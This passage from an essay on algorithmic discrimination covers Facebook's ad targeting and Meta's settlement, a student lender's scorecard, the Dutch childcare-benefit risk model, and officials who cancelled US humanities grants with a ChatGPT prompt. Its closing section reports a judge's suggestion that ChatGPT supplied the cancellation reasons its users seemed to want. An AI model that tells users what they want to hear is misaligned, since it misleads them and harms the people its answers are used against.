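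This matters because American plaintiffs need evidence before they can use a court to get more. Mahon Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, examines housing lawsuits over automated decisions and argues that worries about secret algorithms are overstated, because courts have proved able to make companies disclose relevant information once a case is under way. She thinks the bigger obstacle is collecting enough facts beforehand to file a complaint that a judge will not dismiss. Pincus had two contradictory answers from the same employer and Richardson had a written refusal, but an applicant marked down by a weighted score usually has only the rejection.

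Known cases are therefore skewed towards crude ones, and their number is weak evidence of how common subtle ones are. Few subtle cases may be known because Barocas and Selbst were right that prejudiced employers have little reason to create an elaborate disguise, or because the disguises work. If iTutorGroup's software had used the year of graduation instead of the date of birth, it would have rejected Pincus's second application as well, and she could reasonably have concluded that her age was not the reason.

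## Online redlining: Facebook's advertising tools and a student lender's model

Wendy Pincus could test iTutorGroup's software because she had applied for a job and got an answer, but someone whom a landlord excludes from the audience for an online advert never learns that the flat exists. In 2016 and 2017 reporters showed that Facebook's advertising tools made this kind of exclusion easy, and it took lawsuits and a federal settlement to change them. In a later case, Massachusetts accused a student lender of scoring borrowers partly by how often people from their university had failed to repay. Both cases raise the question of when an ordinary-looking input stands in for race.

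### How an advertiser chose its audience

Advertisers on Facebook used a website to submit an advert, set a budget and describe the people they wanted to reach, for example by location, age and interests. They could also list kinds of people who should not see the advert. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found nearly 50,000 categories that Facebook used to sort its users.

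Facebook assigned some users an "ethnic affinity", such as African American, Asian American or Hispanic, based on the pages and posts they had liked, without asking their race. In October 2016 ProPublica bought an advert aimed at people looking for a home and excluded all three affinities. Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. ProPublica then clarified that the advert did not offer a home and had only used Facebook's housing categories, so the test left some doubt about how Facebook would treat an advert for a real rental.

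Facebook replied that affinity was not the same as race. A white user who liked the right musicians might have the label, and a Black user with other tastes might not. But the label could be wrong about some people and still be useful to a landlord who wanted to keep most Black tenants away. Croll had imagined a company that guessed people's race from their taste in music, and Facebook was offering advertisers a similar guess, ready-made. Facebook did have an innocent use in mind. Steve Satterfield, a manager at the company, explained that an advertiser might exclude the Hispanic group from a campaign in English to compare its results with those of a campaign in Spanish.

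In February 2017 Facebook promised to reject adverts for housing, jobs and credit that targeted racial categories. Advertisers in those fields who selected their audience in other ways would have to certify that they were obeying the law. That November ProPublica repeated its test with an advert for an imaginary flat, and Facebook approved the advert within minutes. Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" to "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors". ProPublica found no other change in the buying system. The new name and menu made the category look less like race, but advertisers could still use it to exclude the same people.

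The reporters then bought dozens of rental adverts that excluded, among others, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advert within three minutes, except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. It never showed the reporters the certification screen.

One of these adverts was targeted by postcode and named no group. ProPublica used census figures to find the Brooklyn postcodes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white, and asked Facebook to show the advert only there. Facebook outlined the chosen neighbourhoods in blue on a map, told ProPublica that the "audience selection is great!" and approved the order. Redlining originally worked this way, by excluding neighbourhoods, and deleting every category that mentioned ethnicity would not have prevented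 it.

Facebook blamed a technical failure for the missing checks and said its system had flagged millions of other adverts. Fortune (2017) reported that later that month Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, told Black members of Congress that the company was stopping advertisers from excluding users by multicultural affinity until it could better prevent misuse.

ProPublica's tests showed that Facebook would carry out a racial exclusion and that its checks would not stop one, but not that any landlord had ordered one. Facebook was in a good position to know whether any had, since each order listed the categories the advertiser had excluded. Kleinberg and colleagues had records like these in mind when they argued that software makes discrimination easier to prove. But the people excluded could not see the orders, and reporters could see only those they had placed themselves.

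### The 2019 settlements and the federal charge

In March 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits over discrimination in housing, job and credit adverts. The groups that had sued included the National Fair Housing Alliance and the American Civil Liberties Union (Eidelson and Frier, 2019, *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in ‘Historic’ Legal Accord*). Nine days after Facebook announced the deal, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company with housing discrimination. The department had closed an earlier inquiry by the time of ProPublica's second test, then opened a new complaint in August 2018.

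The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which ended the federal case, describes what Facebook had changed under the 2019 deal. From December 2019, Facebook offered housing advertisers no targeting options that directly described a protected group or were "semantically or conceptually related" to one. It also published current housing adverts in a searchable public library, so people could still find adverts that were not targeted at them.

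The agreement restricts targeting options related to a protected group, but it counts an option as related only if its name appears to be associated with such a group. An option with a neutral name is therefore not restricted, even if nine in ten of the people in it are white.

Till Speicher and colleagues had already explained the weakness of this approach in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018), which showed that a malicious advertiser could build a highly discriminatory audience on Facebook without using any sensitive category. The advertiser could choose innocuous interests that are much more common in one group. It could upload a list of named people taken from public records, such as the voter files that give each voter's race in some American states. Or it could give Facebook a small, skewed group and ask the software to find more people like them. Speicher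 and colleagues concluded that regulators should judge an advert by the make-up of its audience, regardless of the options used to select it.

Some of Facebook's later limits do apply to the audience itself. Meta, as the company has been called since 2021, tells developers that most adverts for housing, jobs and financial services must include all genders and all ages from 18 to 65 and over. It also sets a minimum radius around a chosen location, which makes it harder to target a few white neighbourhoods in Brooklyn, something a ban on racial category names could not have done.

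### Skew that the advertiser did not ask for

An advertiser's choice of audience determines only who may see an advert. An advertiser with a small budget might choose an audience of a million people and pay for ten thousand displays, and Facebook's software then picks which people see the advert. *Discrimination through optimization*, a 2019 study, found that this step treats groups differently even when the advertiser sets highly inclusive targeting, and that the advertiser's budget and the advert's content both contribute significantly to the skew.

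The researchers attribute the skew partly to the market for adverts. If other advertisers compete harder for women, showing an advert might cost two cents for a woman and one cent for a man, and software that looks for the cheapest displays will spend a small budget mostly on men. The platform's predictions of who will find an advert relevant also contribute. If men have clicked more often on similar adverts, the software shows the new one to more men. Both effects can occur without anybody wanting fewer women to see the advert.

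A landlord who wanted white tenants could select everyone in the city, use a picture that the software is likely to show mostly to white users, and point to his inclusive settings if anyone complained. Newspapers had faced a similar tactic in print. ProPublica reported that the *New York Times*, after losing a housing discrimination case in 1989, began rejecting housing adverts with too many white faces in the photographs, and its software flagged phrases such as "near churches" for a person to check. On Facebook, the picture could influence who saw the advert as well as who felt welcome to reply.

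The U.S. Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over ad targeting and delivery, and settled the same day. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* summarises three allegations. The first was that Meta allowed and encouraged advertisers to choose audiences by protected traits. The second was that its "Lookalike Audience" tool, later renamed "Special Ad Audience", used race, religion and sex to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The third was that its delivery software used protected traits to decide who in the audience saw a housing advert.

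The department alleged both disparate impact and disparate treatment. To show intent, it argued that Meta had deliberately classified users by protected traits and designed software that relied on the classification. It did not claim that anyone at Meta disliked Black tenants. Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement contains no finding against it. The company paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. That was less than two minutes of revenue at the $36 billion a year that Fortune gave for Facebook in 2017.

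### The correction system and its expiry

The more important term of the settlement required Meta to stop using the Special Ad Audience tool for housing adverts and to build what it called a Variance Reduction System. For each housing advert, the system compares the people who could have seen it with those who did. If men would be expected to receive 50 per cent of the displays, based on the eligible audience, but actually receive 58 per cent, the variance for sex is 8 per cent. The system then adjusts delivery to shrink the gap. Meta and the government agreed on separate targets for sex and for race.

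Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods to check whether its software is leaving people out. St George's used much the same clues to mark applicants down. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a user with that name lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The surname alone gives even odds and the area raises them to three to one, so Meta estimates a 75 per cent chance that the user is Black. Meta counts someone as belonging to a group once the estimate for that group reaches 50 per cent.

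The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results for the government. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing adverts from May to August 2024. Among adverts that Meta displayed more than 1,000 times, 85.5 per cent had a variance of 10 per cent or less for race, and 95.1 per cent did for sex. Meta met both targets, which were 81.0 and 91.7 per cent, but about one advert in seven had a variance above 10 per cent for race. Guidehouse calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied, and it tested Meta's method on artificial data because individual records were not available.

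Upturn (2025), an American research and advocacy group, objects that the targets count displays rather than people. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman therefore has no variance, although 100 times as many men as women have seen it. The targets also set no minimum number of displays. If an advert would have had 600 displays to men and 400 to women, Meta could correct it by cutting the men's displays to 400, and no woman would be better off. An advert with 1,100 displays also counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. Upturn adds that the system raises advertisers' costs.

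According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the court's oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. The two sides could have jointly asked the judge to extend it, but no public record appears to show that they did. If they did not, Meta no longer has to run the correction system, report its results to the government or let the government review new targeting options for housing adverts. The department's web page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last revised in December 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so it does not show how the system performed in the final year and a half of scheduled oversight.

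Some restrictions have outlived the settlement's term. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded on 9 July 2026 that Meta still required American housing advertisers to identify themselves and accept limited targeting. Meta can presumably now relax this rule. The government gave up its claims over what Meta did before the settlement, so it would need evidence of later conduct to sue again under the Fair Housing Act.

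Private groups have turned to adverts that the correction system never covered. The system left out education, health care and insurance, according to a commentary from the research institute Brookings. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers adverts for colleges by race. The D.C. Superior Court allowed the case to go ahead in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The group relies on the city's consumer protection law, just as Massachusetts used its own against the student lender.

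### A university's default rate and a green card

Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, contains the allegations, which Earnest denies.

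Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard. People at the company chose the inputs and weights they expected to predict default, and a higher score earned a better interest rate. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often loans associated with a university go into default. The Attorney General alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Two graduates with the same income, savings and record of paying bills could get different offers because more of one graduate's fellow students had defaulted.

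Earnest's second rule was blunter and, until June 2023, automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, the document that proves permanent residence in the United States. The software applied the rule before applicants could complete an application, without considering whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin. If Earnest feared that borrowers would leave the country, it could have weighed that risk along with everything else about the applicant.

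The rejection letters made the scorecard harder to challenge. American law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal. Earnest's staff picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational inputs, including the default rate. When the true reason was missing, staff chose another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed, and an employee then had to explain the decision without being able to see how the software had reached it. The Attorney General did not allege that Earnest meant to hide anything. Even so, a graduate rejected because of her university might have been given a different reason, and so had no cause to ask about the university.

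Earnest also failed to test its models for disparate impact, according to the allegations. Its policy required staff to certify in writing to the compliance officer that each new input complied with fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions from its refinancing business. St George's had likewise built its program to match old decisions without asking whether they were fair.

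Massachusetts did not have to prove that anyone at Earnest wanted fewer Black or Hispanic borrowers. Its consumer protection law forbids unfair practices, and the Attorney General alleged only that the company "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair or deceptive. Carelessness was enough, which made the case much easier to bring but also meant that nobody had to establish why someone at Earnest chose the default rate. On the public evidence, the choice looks careless rather than deliberate.

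Earnest promised never to use the default rate or a university's rank as an input again, and to drop the green-card rule. It must test its lending models for discrimination every year and set up an oversight team that staff can report concerns to without fear of reprisal. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, settings, dates of use and test results, and store the records behind each decision for four years. Kleinberg and colleagues think an investigator needs much the same records.

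### Three explanations for the same loan records

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, using the cohort default rate was proxy discrimination if the rate was useful at least partly because of its link to race. The lender cannot check this without data on race.

Suppose a lender has lent to 1,000 people in each of two postcodes, North and South. In North, 800 of the borrowers belong to a minority, and in South 200 do. In North 180 borrowers (18 per cent) defaulted, and in South 120 (12 per cent) did. The lender has deleted the column that recorded race, so it sees only the number of borrowers and defaults in each postcode. At least three different situations could have produced those numbers.

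| What affects default | Minority, North | Minority, South | Majority, North | Majority, South | Everyone, North | Everyone, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Postcode only | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Both | 19% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 18% | 12% |

In the top row, minority borrowers default more often wherever they live, perhaps because they have less family money to fall back on. In North, 20 per cent of the 800 minority borrowers default (160 people), as do 10 per cent of the 200 majority borrowers (20 people), which gives the 180 defaults that the lender sees. The postcode predicts default only because it predicts who belongs to the minority, so it adds no information once you know someone's group.

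In the middle row, a factory in North has closed and borrowers from both groups are struggling there. The postcode predicts default even among people of the same group, so its usefulness does not come from its link to race. In the bottom row, only part of its usefulness comes from that link.

The arithmetic separates the two parts. The minority share of borrowers is 0.8 in North and 0.2 in South, a difference of 0.6. The gap of 6 points between the postcodes equals the gap between postcodes within each group, plus 0.6 times the gap between the groups:

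- Group only: 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Postcode only: 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 6
- Both: 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6

A model trained without the race column always estimates that a borrower in North is 6 percentage points more likely to default. If the lender refuses everyone in North, it turns away 80 per cent of minority applicants and 20 per cent of majority ones. If default risk depends only on group, this is also bad business, because the lender refuses 200 majority borrowers who default 10 per cent of the time and accepts 200 minority borrowers who default 20 per cent of the time.

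Deleting the race column therefore leaves the proxy in place and removes the information needed to detect it. If the lender keeps the column during training, a model can estimate the postcode's own effect, which is 0, 6 or 3 points depending on the situation. The lender can then score everyone by that effect alone and ignore their race. This removes the part of the prediction that came from race, but it requires data that lenders rarely have, since American credit rules generally forbid them from asking applicants their race except for mortgages. They would have to estimate race, as Meta does. The method also uses race to build the model, which Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to dislike.

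In the top row, postcode predicts family money only through its link with race. Among people of the same racial group, it does not predict family money at all. A lender therefore can't defend its model by claiming that the postcode stood in for family money and had nothing to do with race. The lender could have asked about savings instead.

A better objection is that the words "at least partly" may make the definition too broad. If race predicts default at all, almost any input that differs between groups will get some of its usefulness from race, so the definition could cover nearly every input a lender has. In the bottom row, half of the 6-point gap comes from race, which seems a clear enough case. A share of one twentieth would be less clear, and the definition gives no cut-off.

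The computer scientist Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed a different test in 2017. Under their test, a program uses a proxy if some part of its calculation is closely associated with the protected trait and has a causal influence on the result. The postcode in the lender's model meets both conditions in all three rows, because it is strongly linked to race and changing it changes the decision. Datta and colleagues leave a person to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable. The test does not require data on who defaulted, so an investigator can run it with the program and a sample of people whose race she knows.

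It also looks inside the program, which matters because a proxy can be a combination of inputs. Suppose the minority lives in flats in North and houses in South, while the majority lives in houses in North and flats in South, with equal numbers in each group. Neither the postcode nor the type of home reveals anyone's race by itself, so an investigator who checked the inputs one at a time would pass both, but a program that combined them could sort people perfectly by race.

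In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Michael Carl Tschantz reviewed the competing definitions and found that people who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is. Some definitions rest on statistical association, some on cause and effect, and some on what the person who chose the input intended. The difference matters most when an operator is hiding something. Suppose a lender in the middle row wants to keep the minority out and picks the postcode for that reason. The postcode predicts default within each group, so a check of the loan records would clear it. Prince and Schwarcz's definition still covers this lender, because the postcode is useful to it for excluding the minority, but no calculation on the loan records could show that. The victims could still bring a disparate impact claim, where the law allows one, and argue that another rule would predict default about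 as well.

Conversely, a lender in the top row may fail the check without ever considering race. The check covers only the input, so proof of intent has to come from how somebody chose that input. ProPublica used census figures on race to pick its Brooklyn postcodes, but the order it sent to Facebook listed only the postcodes.

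## Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefit risk model

A government often has people's protected traits on file, while a lender that wants to keep out a minority usually has to find a proxy for race. The Dutch tax service holds the nationality of everyone registered in the Netherlands, and for several years it used this to help decide which parents' childcare benefit to check. Its scoring model was part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

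### How the model scored a claim

The benefit pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. The tax service pays it in advance, usually before checking the claim, and recovers any excess later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number of households receiving it at about 583,000 and describes the system as based on trust and therefore open to abuse. From 2011 the tax service concentrated more on fraud, partly because politicians wanted it to. It increased that focus after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

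In 2013 the service began using a program called the risk classification model. Staff trained it on past claims that they had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for claims that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Staff told the regulator that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month. The service also said that in principle it checked every claim that scored above 0.8.

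One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The scorecard for May 2018 put citizens and non-citizens nine points apart. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted anyone with both a Dutch and a foreign nationality as Dutch. Being foreign was not enough to produce a high score, but it added to the other indicators and made a check more likely. Documents show that the service used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the service said it had begun using it in 2013.

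Training on past decisions can make such an indicator look more useful than it is. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 5 per cent of each group make a mistake. Caseworkers who distrust foreigners check 100 of the Dutch claims and 300 of the foreign ones. They find 5 mistakes in the Dutch claims and 15 in the foreign ones. If the records treat every unchecked claim as correct, foreigners appear three times as likely to make mistakes. A model trained on those records will send more foreign claims for checking, which produces more records of the same kind. The tax service did not document the model's training before March 2016, so it would be hard to tell whether the first training examples were skewed like this.

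### From a high score to a repayment demand

A high score held up the payment while a caseworker reviewed the claim, often after asking the parent for documents. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's analysis of the model, the caseworker could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however small. The service could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature on the nursery contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the cost.

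If a low-paid mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year, the state pays up to 96 per cent, or €14,400, and she owes the nursery the other €600. If she pays €200 too little, the tax service can demand the whole €14,400 back. The service also assumed, without checking, that anyone it had labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and it refused to let these parents repay in instalments. High earners get about a third of their costs back, so one with the same bill would have to repay about €5,000. The poorest parents therefore faced the largest demands, and many of them belonged to ethnic minorities.

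An early official estimate was that the service had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 had come forward. These figures cover the whole scandal, and most of these parents probably never had a high score from the model. The service also accused many parents through investigations of entire childcare agencies, led by a fraud team. Documents show the citizenship indicator in use for 31 months. At 100 claims a month, caseworkers would have reviewed about 3,100 claims in that time, or more if they checked every score above 0.8.

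### Searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians

The fraud team and the benefits department used nationality more openly than the model did. In July 2013 an official asked for a monthly count of benefit applications by nationality, to spot sudden increases. When the team received a tip about a childcare agency, it looked up the nationalities of the parents involved, because it thought a group with a shared background might be organising fraud. Nationality was a standard field in these searches, and the service ran 213 of them between May 2018 and February 2019.

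In January 2014 the service searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, and found 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The search followed a tip that 120 to 150 people had claimed false tax deductions for charitable gifts. The regulator could not discover why this tip had led to a search of all Ghanaian applicants. A month later the service searched for all Bulgarian applicants after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again. It found 363 people, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

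The Ghanaian search covered anyone with Ghanaian nationality, including people who were also Dutch. The model treated those people as Dutch, so the manual search included people whom the model's indicator did not flag. The people who did the search concluded that they had found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and that any pattern was more likely to come from where people lived. The tax service said it took the matter no further, but the regulator could not confirm this.

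### Whether the service discriminated deliberately

The tax service had an innocent reason to record nationality. Foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the proof they need depends on their nationality. Citizens of other EU countries must register with a Dutch municipality, while most other foreigners need a residence permit. The regulator accepted that the service needed to know applicants' nationality to decide who was entitled to the benefit.

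Checking eligibility does not explain the model's use of citizenship, however. The model had no indicator for a residence permit or municipal registration, so a Polish nurse who was registered in Utrecht and entitled to the benefit got the same extra risk as someone with no right to live in the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that the service could have combined citizenship, registration and permits in one indicator, which would have predicted eligibility better and depended less on nationality. The service also said it dropped the indicator in 2018 because citizenship no longer helped to predict errors, but the law had not changed, so an eligibility check would still have been needed.

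The service thus chose to treat foreigners who were equally entitled to the benefit worse than Dutch citizens. This was disparate treatment even if the service's only aim was to find more errors, and the regulator called it discriminatory. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the whole system "was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (Associated Press, *Dutch watchdog*, 2020).

There is less agreement about racial prejudice. The regulator could not establish that the service had used nationality to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that it could have foreseen this effect. Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling and argued that the choice of indicator and the searches together showed that racial prejudice had motivated the service. It also cited officials who had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The regulator found an email in which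 an official asked for a list of applications by "ethnicity", though the tax service said the writer had meant nationality.

The model alone is weak evidence of racial prejudice, since it treated Dutch citizens of Turkish or Moroccan descent like any other Dutch citizens. The remarks and the Ghanaian search are stronger evidence of prejudice, at least among the staff involved. They do not show that the people who built the model shared those views, or that anyone adopted the model to hide them.

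The service misled the regulator, which began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July the service wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that the first statement was incorrect and the second not entirely complete. The service still held the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in May 2018. Whoever wrote the 2017 letter may have lied or may not have known how the model worked. An official had also deleted the results of the monthly counts, citing privacy law, so the regulator could not tell how often the service had run them or what it had done with them.

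### How responsibility disappeared

Suppose a Polish mother in Rotterdam is entitled to the benefit but has forgotten to sign her nursery contract. The model ranks her claim among the riskiest, partly because she is not Dutch, and she receives a demand for €14,400. Her case falls into an accountability gap even though the tax service built and ran the model itself, leaving no vendor to blame, and the finance minister is legally responsible for its use of personal data.

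The model's builders can truthfully say that training determined the weight given to citizenship, but it could do so only because someone had included citizenship among the indicators.

The caseworker can truthfully say that the system selected the claim and that the contract was unsigned. The service did not tell caseworkers why the model had picked a claim, so this one may never learn that the mother's nationality played a part. A Dutch mother with the same unsigned contract was less likely to have a caseworker look at it. The government later told Amnesty International that the regulator had not found that staff ended benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that it had never claimed they did, and that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model selected people for checks.

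Managers could cite political pressure, since they had to show that the new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. This rewarded demands for repayment whether or not the accusations were right. But they had also been warned. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the service's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

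Ministers relied on information from the service, but they also set the policy it carried out. An advisory committee found that the benefits department had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. Politicians had demanded strict action against fraud, and parliament had passed the laws that supported it.

The mother could go to court, but a judge would ask whether she had met the conditions for the benefit, and she had not signed the contract. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the tax service's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The judge would not have learned from her file that nationality had helped to select her. Parents who asked the service which document was missing or wrong often got no answer, so she might not have known what to contest.

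Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, with help from people who reported their suspicions to the regulator. From 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published the parents' stories. Parents could not run a paired test, as Pincus and Collier could, because they could not resubmit their claims with a different nationality and did not know the model existed.

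### Inquiries, fines and compensation

In May 2020 the finance ministry reported possible crimes by its own tax service, including discrimination by officials, to the public prosecutors, who announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation. Dutch law generally protects the state itself from prosecution, so a case would have needed individual suspects. A few weeks before the prosecutors' announcement, a parliamentary committee had concluded that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the benefits, had resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election two months later, and he led the next government. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, found that the government, parliament and the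 courts had all failed people.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It departed from its usual scale of penalties, which a lawyer at Pinsent Masons took as a sign of how serious the violation was. A further fine of €3.7 million concerned a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). The proceeds of such fines belong to the treasury, so both fines went from one part of the state to another.

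In May 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax service, after investigators examined how staff used the blacklist. The term covers rules and habits that produce unequal treatment, whether or not anyone intends it, so the government could use the term without saying that any particular official was prejudiced.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the service had wrongly accused. Amnesty International objected that this did nothing specific for people the model had selected partly because of their nationality. Efforts to repair the damage are still under way in 2026, and the minister in charge is Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo. Officials have nearly finished assessing individual parents and are now mainly settling claims for additional losses, according to the government progress report reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie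 toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

Four in five of these claimants choose a foundation that hears their story and sets their compensation. It closes about 300 cases a month and would need to close at least 675 to meet the government's target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The budget is heading towards €12 billion, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that thousands of objections are waiting for a decision. Palmen hopes to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) says the government is likely to miss that date and each extra year would cost about €200 million.

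### The British visa-sorting tool

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, also used nationality to decide whom to check, but it had a legal power that the Dutch tax service lacked. From 2015 its "streaming tool" sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, and officials examined the red ones most closely. The tool used a secret list of nationalities that counted against an applicant. British equality law lets ministers authorise some discrimination by nationality in immigration decisions, so the list was not in itself illegal.

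The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the legal organisation Foxglove. They argued that officials refused more applicants from listed countries because they examined those applicants more closely, and that the refusals then helped to justify keeping the countries on the list. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a judge heard the case, and did not accept the allegations. No court therefore decided whether ministers' power to authorise discrimination covered a list compiled in this way.

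## The ChatGPT prompt used to cancel United States humanities grants

In March 2025 two American officials sorted humanities grants by typing a question into ChatGPT and pasting its answers into a spreadsheet. In early April they cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars, writers and learned societies sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. She found that the officials had sorted grants by race, sex and other protected traits, and she rejected the argument that the software was to blame.

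Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities in 1965 to pay for research, teaching, museums and archives. Experts and staff assess each application, a council of private citizens advises, and the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose name for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. He also ordered them to stop funding what he called "gender ideology". In February he told agencies to review all their grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body he had set up. DOGE sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the National Endowment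 for the Humanities. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or judged a humanities project.

### From staff ratings to ChatGPT

The endowment's staff had already listed every grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection to the forbidden subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the ratings were used to identify grants for possible termination, but staff cancelled nothing at this stage.

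Fox had also started searching the grant descriptions before he first met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. He looked for words that he kept in a spreadsheet tab called "Detection Codes", including "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour), "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he later admitted were subjective. One grant under "Craziest Grants" would have let people explore Mesa Verde, an ancient Native American site, in virtual reality.

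Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff who knew the field had marked not applicable. For each one, he pasted the short description from the endowment's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. The spreadsheet of these queries has more than 1,100 rows. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

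### Why the question favoured a yes

The words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold, and almost any history project has some connection to a group of people. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The required format did not allow "unclear" as an answer, and it put the verdict before the explanation. Because a language model produces its text in order, ChatGPT had already answered yes or no before it wrote its reasons. The 120-character limit allowed only about twenty words.

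The grant descriptions made ChatGPT more likely to answer yes. Congress had told the endowment to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to pay particular attention to underrepresented scholars and institutions. Applicants therefore had good reason to stress those qualities, and Fox's question made the language that had helped them win grants a reason for cancellation.

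A fairer prompt would have defined DEI, asked whether promoting it was the project's main purpose, allowed "unclear" as an answer and required a quotation from the description. Running the same descriptions through both prompts would show how much the wording mattered. McMahon mentions no such test. She suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Language models do tend to give users the answers they seem to want, but her explanation is a guess, and the wording alone could explain many of the answers.

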